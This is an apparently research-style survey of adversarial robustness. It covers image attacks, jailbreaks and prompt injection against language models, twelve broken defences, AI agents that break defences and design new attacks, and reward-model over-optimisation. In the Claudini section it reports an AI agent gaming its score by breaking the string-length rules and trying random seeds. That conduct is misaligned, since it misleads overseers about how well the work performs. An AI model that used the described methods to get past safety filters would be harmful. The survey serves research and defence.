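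In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) ran one attack per perturbation type on each training image. They trained models either on all the resulting images or only on the one with the highest loss. These models usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained on a single type. The computation needed for the attacks also grows in proportion to the number of types.

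They proved that some conflict is unavoidable in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable coordinate that is right 95% of the time and 3,072 fragile ones that each lean slightly towards the label. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.11 can reverse the lean of every fragile coordinate but can't flip the reliable one. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the reliable coordinate but would need about 333 to reverse all the fragile ones.

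A +1 input after the L-infinity attack follows exactly the same distribution as a −1 input after the L1 attack. In both, the reliable coordinate is +1 with a probability of 95%, and the fragile ones lean towards −1. A classifier that classifies a share q of the first group correctly therefore classifies only 1 − q of the second correctly. Its accuracy averaged over the two attacks is at most 50%, which it could reach by ignoring the input.

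Real images are less extreme, and better training can improve the balance between robustness to different norms. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate attacks with a single attack, multi steepest descent. Each iteration tries one step for each norm, projects each result into the matching ball, and continues from the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.03 for ℓ∞, they reported a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the simpler combinations.

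The last row of the table shows a model from Maini and colleagues under newer attacks. Its L1 accuracy is at most 40.3% at the same budget of 12. Its L-infinity accuracy is 35.5% at a budget of 0.031, so its union accuracy is at most 35.5%. If this is the model behind the reported 47.0%, the original tests missed many adversarial examples. The ResNet-18 trained only for L2 is also more accurate than this model in all three norms. Later improvements in training probably explain much of that lead, so it does not show that training on several norms is useless.

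Progress since then has been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026) describes a network that sends each picture to a suitable mixture of specialised subnetworks. The network reached a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for multi steepest descent. On a hundred-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 39.65% and 35.84%. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) showed that proofs can also cover several norms. But a model that resists perturbations in all of these norms can still fail on a change that no norm describes well.

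### Eight attacks the model has not seen

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark of such changes and later extended it to models from 2023. They wrote 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each one is a function A(x, δ) that turns a picture x and some hidden settings δ into an altered picture. PGD searches over δ within a norm limit, so the settings change only a little while the pixels may change a lot. Eight attacks count towards the score:

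- **Wood** overlays rings like those in timber, and the attacker bends them.
- **Glitch** cuts the picture into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each.
- **JPEG** perturbs the compressed form of the picture.
- **Gabor** covers parts of the picture with patterned noise.
- **Kaleidoscope** overlays coloured polygons.
- **Pixel** averages the colours within blocks, by an amount that the attacker sets for each block.
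- **Elastic** warps the picture.
- **Snow** adds flakes of adjustable brightness.

The score, called UA2, is the model's average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. Designers may not train on these eight, but they may use the other eleven for tuning. The test depends on the gradient search, which brought accuracy down to 7.2%, whereas a random search with 1,000 tries per picture left it at 74.1%. People classified 91.2% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 95.4% of the originals, but only 80.2% of those attacked with Glitch.

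The table shows some of the ImageNet results. The L-infinity column gives accuracy under ordinary PGD at 4/255, and the last column gives the lowest of the eight accuracies.

| Model | Clean (%) | L-infinity (%) | UA2 (%) | Worst of the eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained for L-infinity | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained for L2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
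| ConvNeXt-base, trained for L-infinity | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| ViT-base, trained for L-infinity | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

Adversarial training helps against attacks it did not include. L-infinity training raised the ResNet-50's score from 1.6% to 10.0%, and L2 training raised it to 13.9%. A ConvNeXt of the same size as the one in the table, but without adversarial training, scored 9.7%, less than half the score of the adversarially trained version.

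L-infinity robustness nevertheless predicts the score poorly across different kinds of model. Kaufmann and colleagues call the two "correlated, but distinct" and give no coefficient, but the correlation calculated from the ten models in their main table is about 0.44. This estimate is rough because they chose those models to show the best results and a few baselines. An ordinary ConvNeXt-V2 with no L-infinity robustness scores nearly twice as high as the ResNet-50 trained for it.

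There is reason to doubt DINOv2's first place. Its accuracy under PGD barely falls as the budget grows, from 16.7% at 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, which suggests that the attack's search got stuck. Two of AutoAttack's components cut its accuracy to 0.0% at all three budgets tested. The eight attacks in the benchmark also use ordinary PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% there may also be too high.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how a model would do against an attacker who can choose the attack. The ConvNeXt trained for L-infinity averages 22.3%, but its accuracy against kaleidoscope is only 2.5%. No model in the main table exceeds 14.2% on its worst attack. The problem was more severe in *MultiRobustBench*, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues with nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The 16 models it tested did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick the attack, according to Talluri (2026)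 in *AUTO-ART*.

Some methods improve on training for a single norm. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, a method that learns its own training noise to resist several norms scored 51.1%. This is a gain of 11.3 points over an L-infinity model listed in an appendix at 39.8%, although the main text gives the best single-norm score as 21.4%. Adding PixMix, which varies the training images, to L-infinity training raised the score from 41.4% to 47.4%.

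### Rotations, patches and patterns on real objects

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to rotations and small shifts can conflict with L-infinity robustness. In their example, a shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the only reliable value to any of 49 positions. A classifier that relies on this value may fail to locate it after the shift. Ignoring those positions leaves only fragile values, which an L-infinity attacker can reverse.

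Attackers can also mix types, for instance by using half the allowed noise and half the allowed rotation. For a linear classifier, mixing noise from two norms gains nothing, because if one shifts the score by a and the other by b, the mixture shifts it by at most a weighted average of the two. But Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing L-infinity noise with rotation can beat either alone, so robustness to each separately doesn't guarantee robustness to the mixture.

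A patch attack can change the pixels in one region of an image by any amount. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a standard ImageNet image. Inside it, a colour value can change by up to 64 times the usual L-infinity budget, so certificates for that budget do not apply. Attackers can print such a patch and put it in front of a camera.

Stripes can fool a stereo camera without any fine calculation by the attacker. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes work led by Sara Rampazzi on these cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views. The system finds the same point in both images, measures how far it has shifted between them (its disparity), and divides a constant by the disparity to get the distance. If the constant is 300, a disparity of 15 pixels means 20 metres. On a striped surface, the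 system can match a stripe with its neighbour. If the neighbour is 5 pixels along, the disparity becomes 20 and the estimate drops to 15 metres.

When Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous car's perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger braking. The team found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A small pattern can cause the error, and so can an ordinary fence. The university's account gives no success rates, so the size of the risk on real roads remains unclear.

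### Is the norm ball the wrong problem?

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) urge researchers to look beyond small-norm attacks. They point out that malware need not resemble a harmless program as long as the detector passes it, and that someone trying to get a film past a copyright filter can rotate or distort it. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same case, citing *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a 2018 paper by Gilmer, Adams and others. They give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation.

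Defenders of the norm ball, including Carlini and colleagues (2019), reply that a model that fails this simple test will also fail harder ones. This holds whenever the real attacker can make any change within the norm ball as well as larger changes, because a model with 0% accuracy against attacks in the ball then also has 0% accuracy against the larger set.

Some real attackers cannot reach every point in the norm ball. Someone with a projector, for example, cannot set each pixel of a car's camera image separately. A model's failure within the ball is therefore weak evidence that it would fail against such attackers. The ordinary ConvNeXt-V2 has 0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but 39.1% under elastic warping.

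The reply also explains only why failing the simple test is a bad sign. Progress on the leaderboards matters only if passing the test suggests robustness to other attacks, and the evidence for that is mixed. L-infinity training raised UA2 scores considerably, but it left a CIFAR-10 model with 4.4% accuracy against L1 attacks.

The critics give examples of attackers who ignore small norm limits, but they don't measure how common such attackers are. An advertiser whose advert must still look good does face something like a limit on visible change. The proposed replacement also keeps much of the old approach, since each attack by Kaufmann and colleagues has a norm limit on its hidden settings. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that simplified problems drive progress and object mainly to relying on just one. The norm ball is therefore a useful early test for a model, but a poor basis for deciding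 that a system is safe to deploy.

### Defences meant for unknown attacks

Designers who cannot list the attacks in advance can try to detect suspicious inputs. Detectors have a poor record against adaptive attacks, which broke ten of them in 2017. Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect even without an adversary. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that detectors for large images could not reliably flag random noise of a kind they had not seen. False alarms are also a problem. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector flags 1% of ordinary inputs, it raises about 100 false alarms for every attack.

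A model can also abstain when it is unsure. A fair test counts an attack as successful only if the model gives a wrong answer without abstaining. It also reports how many unaltered inputs the model rejects, because a model that always abstains never errs. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, a 2020 method by Stutz and colleagues, aims to make a model unsure about altered pictures so that it can reject them. Scionis and colleagues tested what appears to be Stutz and colleagues' model and found 0% accuracy under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. They counted every wrong label as a failure, however unsure the model was, so they did not test the method as its designers intended.

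Abstaining helps only if refusing to answer is safe. In the Florida case, the cautious response was itself harmful, because a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it.

Limiting queries has better support, if the weights stay secret. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that defending a system against attackers who can send few or no queries may be practical. Kaufmann and colleagues' transfer tests, on 1,000 pictures, indicate how much secrecy could help. A small ConvNeXt-V2 scored 12% under the eight attacks when the attacker had its weights. The model scored 65% to 68% when the attacker computed the changes on one of three other models, not far below its 75% under random settings. These attackers made no special effort to improve transfer, so a determined one would do better. Query limits also fail if an attacker can open many accounts, and they don't help against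 a pattern that works on many models at once.

Updating won't stop every attack, but it is meant to shorten how long the successful ones work. Dai and colleagues have studied training that adds new attack types over time without losing robustness to the old ones. Talluri reports that it covered more than 100 combinations of attacks but has no guarantee against types outside its training. The weakness of updating, as with the ad blockers, is that each update prepares the system for the previous generation of attacks. Rampazzi's team instead changed how the system matches repeated patterns, to remove the cause of the error rather than train on more examples of it. That should cover patterns nobody has tried yet, but only if they exploit the same weakness.

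### What an honest claim can contain

A claim about robustness to future attacks can be strong if it specifies the allowed changes and rests on a certificate. Without a certificate, it has to be a dated upper estimate of accuracy. For the ResNet-18 trained against L2 changes, the claim could read: "On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, attacks known in July 2026 leave at most 77.1% accuracy for L2 changes up to 0.5, and at most 43.1% for L1 changes up to 12." It should also state what the attacker knew, how many queries were allowed, and whether the figure is an average over attack types or holds when the attacker picks the most damaging one.

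The best available evidence about changes outside the named set is a test on attack types that the designers did not use, and it supports only a weak claim. DINOv2's accuracy under eight such attacks ranges from 14.2% to 46.2%. Even if future attacks were random draws from the same population as these eight, the average of 27.7% would have a standard error of about 5 points, and accuracy under any single new attack could easily be 14 points higher or lower. But real attackers keep whatever works, so a designer should expect accuracy under the next successful attack to be below the average, and should say how quickly the system can be changed once someone finds that attack.

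## What do language models change, as targets and as attackers?

Many language models can act on the text they read, for example by sending email or running code. Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden, such as help with building a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Researchers study both with ideas they developed for images, although the problem is harder to define for text. Language models can also write attack code themselves, so adaptive attacks take less work against any defence, including those for images.

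### Why text has no natural norm ball

The norm ball suits images because the correct label depends on the picture, and a small enough change doesn't alter the label. A jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, and the forbidden answer is wrong whatever the prompt. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers therefore almost always put no limit on the text an attacker can use.

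A limit on the number of altered words would be a poor substitute for a norm bound. Adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a film review, and a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if it changes every word.

Without a budget, there is no agreed set of inputs over which to take the worst case or issue a certificate, and two laboratories can no longer check that they tested the same thing. It also becomes unclear what counts as an attack. If someone pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful text, but Rando and colleagues point out that this reveals no new weakness. Attackers who have the weights can also retrain the model. Retraining an image classifier would be pointless as an attack, since it would only ruin the attacker's own copy, but a retrained language model may reveal dangerous knowledge.

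### Why gradients help less with words

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 30,000 to 150,000 entries. It converts each token into a list of numbers, so an attacker with the weights can still compute a gradient. But PGD relies on steps small enough for the gradient to stay accurate, and a token can't be changed slightly. Replacing it with another token moves the input to a distant point, where the gradient may be inaccurate.

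The best-known white-box attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to shortlist token replacements, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps with 512 model queries per step, or 256,000 queries to find one 20-token string. By comparison, Auto-PGD takes 100 steps per run in AutoAttack. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token strings, so even 256,000 queries cover almost none of them.

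The attacker also needs a loss to optimise, but no formula measures harm, so GCG usually raises the probability that the reply begins with words of agreement. A model can begin that way and then write nothing harmful, so raising this probability does not always make the attack stronger. Rando and colleagues judged in 2025 that people were still better than automated methods at finding worst-case inputs, whereas automated methods are better at finding them for images.

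### Why success is harder to score

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label changes, but scoring a jailbreak requires deciding whether free text is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts often cannot tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Most studies now leave the decision to another language model. Many of these judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can also score almost perfectly without being effective. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

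Prompt injections are easier to score, because an evaluator can check whether the model took the injected action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In both cases, it is hard to measure how much a defence reduces the model's usefulness. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and no single figure comparable to a classifier's clean accuracy measures how useful a general assistant remains. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

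Rando and colleagues report a counter-argument that jailbreaks might be the simpler problem, because a classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain answers and can always refuse. Being able to refuse is an advantage, but it has not yet made defences hard to break.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a fixed list of known attacks or with a general-purpose attack on a small computing budget. The defences fall into four groups:

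- **Prompting** adds text that reminds the model of its task. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material.
- **Training on known attacks** teaches the model to resist examples that the designers collected or generated.
- **Filters** are separate classifiers that block suspicious inputs or outputs.
- **Secret checks** rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the model makes the same tool calls again, the instruction must have come from the untrusted material.

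The researchers used four kinds of search. The first used gradient methods similar to GCG. The second used reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks and is rewarded for the ones that work. The third was evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of attacks and uses a language model to vary the best ones. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers picked the automated method they thought most likely to succeed.

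| Defence | Group | Automated search | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Evolutionary | above 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Evolutionary | above 95 |
| RPO | Prompting | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Evolutionary | 96 |
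| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Evolutionary | above 90 |
| PIGuard | Filter | Evolutionary | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Secret check | Reinforcement learning | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Secret check | Evolutionary | 76, or 95 with knowledge of the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A thorough search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence, and knowledge of its design added 19 percentage points. Much of the gap between the original figures and the new ones therefore seems to come from more thorough search alone.

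The failure of the trained defences matches an earlier result from images, where training on a fixed set of perturbations gave little protection but recomputing the perturbations during training gave some. Filters still stop simple attacks, and Nasr and colleagues consider them a useful but limited part of a defence.

The success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence was tested on the benchmark its designers had used. They also don't show what resources an attack needs, because the researchers assumed a well-funded attacker and tested only whether each defence would break. The rates for automated attacks may understate how vulnerable the defences are. On a subset of the cases, evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

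### Are larger models harder to attack?

Making a language model larger does not by itself reliably make it more robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters into text classifiers, which made a successful attack easy to define, and attacked them with GCG and two other methods. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

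They then trained the classifiers in rounds, recomputing the attacks against the current model each time. On several tasks, five rounds lowered attack success from above 90% to below 20%. The attacker still had the advantage at every size. If the defender doubled the computation spent on this training, the attacker could regain the same success rate by less than doubling the computation spent on the attack.

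This advantage shrank as the models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defending a large enough model could eventually take less compute than attacking it. They extrapolate from a trend in classifiers of at most 12 billion parameters and assume that the attack stays similar to the ones in training. Models trained to resist text added at the end of a prompt did not reliably resist text added at the beginning, whatever their size.

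Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured robustness by the computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time. GCG needed 20 times as much computation against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion in the same family. An attack that only applies ready-made templates needed 2.8 times as much, and it still succeeded against the larger model 94% of the time within ten tries.

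Most of the twentyfold rise comes from model size. Each GCG step runs the target model more than a hundred times, so a step against a model about 15 times larger takes about 15 times as much compute, even if the model is no more resistant to attack. The study also stopped GCG after ten steps instead of the usual 500 and included no adaptive attacks.

Safety training can make a model more robust to one attack but less robust to another, much as training a classifier against perturbations in one norm can leave it vulnerable to perturbations in another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. With the extra training, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 75% for an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request, but rose from 36% to 67% for GCG. They attribute the rise to training on prompts in ordinary language,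 which look nothing like the strings GCG produces.

### Does more reasoning time help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, more robust to attack. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model answered 42. On many tasks with such clear rules, attack success fell towards zero as reasoning time grew. The models had received no adversarial training for these tasks. Extra reasoning also improves their ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.

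Extra reasoning helped less when the rule was vague. Attackers seeking forbidden help could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the policy, and their success rate did not fall as the model reasoned longer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can use extra time to apply a clear law better but not to fill gaps in the law.

Later studies disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect:

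- *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested open-weight models on harmful requests that they had to piece together from parts of a long text. At the longest length, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of safe responses from 12% to 63%.
- Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, put nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most did much better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.
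- *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning helped, or at least did no harm, when only the final answer counted. When the intermediate steps counted as well, robustness fell steadily as reasoning grew longer.
- *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that its measure of alignment failures under perturbed inputs rose from 20.8% to 33.1% when the reasoning length doubled from 2,048 to 4,096.

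Different models, attacks and measures probably account for part of the disagreement. The most demanding recent test suggests that more reasoning helps slightly. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections and used it against GPT-5.6-Terra, a 2026 model from OpenAI. The attacker succeeded within ten tries in 48.4% of cases at low reasoning effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high. With 560 test cases, chance could explain much of that difference. More reasoning may therefore help a lot against a careless attack but little against an attacker that has practised on the target.

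### Agents that break image defences

Language models can also do the work of the human attackers described in earlier sections. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break defences for image classifiers without help. An agent receives a description of the defence and its code, and must write a program that produces adversarial examples. The result is easy to check, because an attack succeeds only if the image is misclassified and the perturbation stays within the norm ball.

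Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) started from 612,495 papers to collect defences for the benchmark's first version. They narrowed these to 211 distinct defences with public code and managed to run the code for 46 of them, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 exercises from a Google course on evaluating robustness. These are also published defences, but the course's creators had rewritten them to be short and easy to read.

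| Attacker | Exercises broken (%) | Real defences broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

The exercises and the real defences draw on the same literature, so the gap between them comes mostly from the difficulty of working with untidy research code. The human attackers of 2018 also spent most of their time rebuilding defences. Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 were almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so a test with only exercises would not have shown most of the progress between the two models.

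Other researchers had already broken some of the 51 defences, and the agents might have seen those attacks in training. This does not seem to have helped much, since even giving an agent the paper describing the attack barely improved its success rate.

These scores date from 2025. The latest model in Carlini's public table of the agents' runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude Sonnet 3.7, and nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models. Agents have since become much better at working with large codebases, so they would probably score well above 37% now.

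### Agents that design new attacks

The agents in *Claudini* (2026) wrote general attack algorithms. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the code and results of 33 published white-box attacks, along with a program that scored any new method under a fixed computing budget. In each run, the agent repeated a cycle of reading the results, writing a variant and testing it for about 100 rounds.

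Two of the runs targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that screens messages for harmful content. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best methods from the two runs got 75% and 80% of those requests past the filter, compared with 48% for the best published attack.

In another run, the agent developed an attack method on a harmless task, making three small models output random strings of tokens. The same method forced Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection, to output a chosen word on all 50 test instructions. The best published attack succeeded on 82%, even after automatic tuning of its settings.

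Few of the ideas were new, as the paper acknowledges. The agent mostly combined parts of published attacks and tuned their settings, and its more original contributions were ways to restart a search that had got stuck. It also depended on the library of earlier work. Its best loss on the puzzle was 0.12 with the full library, but 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. The lack of new ideas gives defenders little reassurance, since Tramèr and colleagues needed only known techniques to break all thirteen defences in 2020.

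Late in one run, the agent began to game its score, for instance by making the attack string longer than the rules allowed and by trying random seeds until one scored well. These tricks improved the training score but did not work on the held-out requests, which shows why automated attackers need a separate test too. The methods also require the target's weights, so they cannot run directly on a closed model.

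### What happens to a defence tested once

Robustness figures go out of date sooner when automated search for attacks takes little compute. In Yin and colleagues' tests, two leading trained attackers never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, but the team's own attacker, with only four billion parameters, succeeded within ten tries in 93.8% of cases.

The earlier zeros were little evidence of Luna's robustness, because a trained attacker learns from its successes and these attackers had none. If one attempt in 10,000 works and the attacker makes ten attempts at each task, only about one task in 1,000 contains a success. PGD fails in a similar way on a rounded picture, where the search never starts. Yin and colleagues solved the problem by training their attacker on a series of increasingly robust models, so that it always had some successes. It also succeeded within ten tries in 47.3% of cases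 against GPT-6-Luna, which it had never trained against.

Testing a strong model only with fixed attacks can miss most of the remaining risk. AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models stopped almost all of the attacks that used fixed disguises, and most of the successful attacks came from adaptive search.

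An attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker can repeat it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections got past the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some scenarios evidently resist almost every attempt while others fail after a few. A success rate without the number of attempts is therefore about as uninformative as an image result without its perturbation budget.

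Evaluators can also report what a break costs. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the price of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. In July 2026 the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the fields tested. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. These prices assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit, and a better toolkit could lower them.

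### How defenders can use the same tools

Defenders can put the automated attacker inside the training loop, as adversarial training does with PGD. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used a trained attacker to find and fix weaknesses in its browser agent. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which OpenAI trained an attacking model and a group of defending models together, rewarding the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. OpenAI then used the attacker's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6.

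GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of new scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Only nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people did better than automated search. The two comparisons used different targets and scenarios, but people are no longer always the stronger attackers.

After the training, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, with no loss of ordinary abilities. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one type of attack that reached success rates above 95% on GPT-5.1 but stays below 10% on Sol.

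Two months later, Yin and colleagues reported that their attacker succeeded in a single attempt 69.6% of the time against Luna and 18.3% of the time against Terra. These results do not contradict OpenAI's, because the scenarios were different and neither figure is for Sol. But they suggest that training against one strong attacker may leave a family of models vulnerable to another, and a developer should keep some attackers out of training to check for this.

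Developers of closed models have one lasting advantage, because they can run white-box searches such as those in *Claudini* on their own weights, while outsiders can only send queries or transfer attacks from other models. Retesting is also becoming easier. Yin and colleagues' attacker initially had a 35.5% success rate within ten tries against Muse-Spark-1.2, a model it had not been trained against, and further training raised this to 82.3%. A developer who keeps such an attacker can train it against each new model before release, and again whenever someone publishes a better search method.

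## What happens when one AI system optimises a score computed by another?

Developers train many language models to raise a score that another model computes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The developers then train a second model, the policy, to write answers that get high scores. The score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want. If the reward model gives some bad answers high scores, training pushes the policy towards those answers, much as PGD alters a picture to make a classifier mislabel it.

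### The proxy argument

In a 2022 post on open problems in AI safety, Woodside and Hendrycks suggest that future AI systems may pursue goals specified by other AI systems. For example, one model could encode a proxy for human values, and another could be trained to maximise the proxy's score. Because training reinforces whatever raises the score, the second model would in effect attack the first, even without a hostile aim, by searching for inputs that the first scores too highly. Making the proxy harder to fool would therefore make it safer to optimise. If its errors became hard enough to exploit, the easiest way to raise the score would be to do what people want.

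To see why strong optimisation selects for error, write the proxy score of an answer as X + Z, where X is the answer's true value and Z is the reward model's error. An answer can reach the top of the ranking through a large X, a large Z or both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split when X and Z are independent and normally distributed. If both have a mean of zero, the average true value of an answer with proxy score s is

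s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When true value and error have equal variances, half of a high score is error on average. Suppose both variances are 1 and a program picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers. The chosen answer's score averages about 4.6, of which 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error, although the average error over all the answers is zero.

In this model, the winner's true value still rises with the number of answers, but only half as fast as its score. The true value can fall only if the reward model makes larger errors at the extremes. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that earns it a score of 10, although its true value is −3. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 answers gives an average true value of about 1.05, because the phrase turns up only 1% of the time. With 100 answers, the average is 1.32. With 1,000 answers, the phrase turns up 63% of the time, and an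 answer containing it is almost always picked, so the average falls to −1.05. This reward model would look excellent in a test on random answers, because it is badly wrong about only one in 1,000.

### How the two problems compare

| | Norm-bounded attack on a classifier | Optimising a reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Search method | Gradient steps on one input | Reinforcement learning, or sampling many answers and keeping the best |
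| Budget | A norm limit on each input | A limit on average drift from the starting policy |
| Access | Usually the weights | Usually only the scores |
| Repetition | Starts afresh on each picture | Carries over from one prompt to the next |
| Failure | A wrong label | A high score for a bad answer |

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which also appears in TRADES. Here it is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers the trained policy writes. A norm budget limits the change to each picture separately, but a limit on average KL allows rare, extreme changes. Raising the probability of one bad answer from one in a million to one in a hundred produces a KL of only about 0.08, compared with 13.8 if the policy gave that answer every time.

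A policy with access only to the scores is a black-box attacker, but one that can make a very large number of queries. Training also stores successful tricks in the policy's weights, so it can reuse them on new prompts, whereas PGD starts from scratch on each image.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Measuring how true value changes during training would take many human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

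They used two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With d for the square root of the KL, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

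For best-of-n, the KL has an exact formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. The following example uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.4, so the true gain is d(1 − 0.4d):

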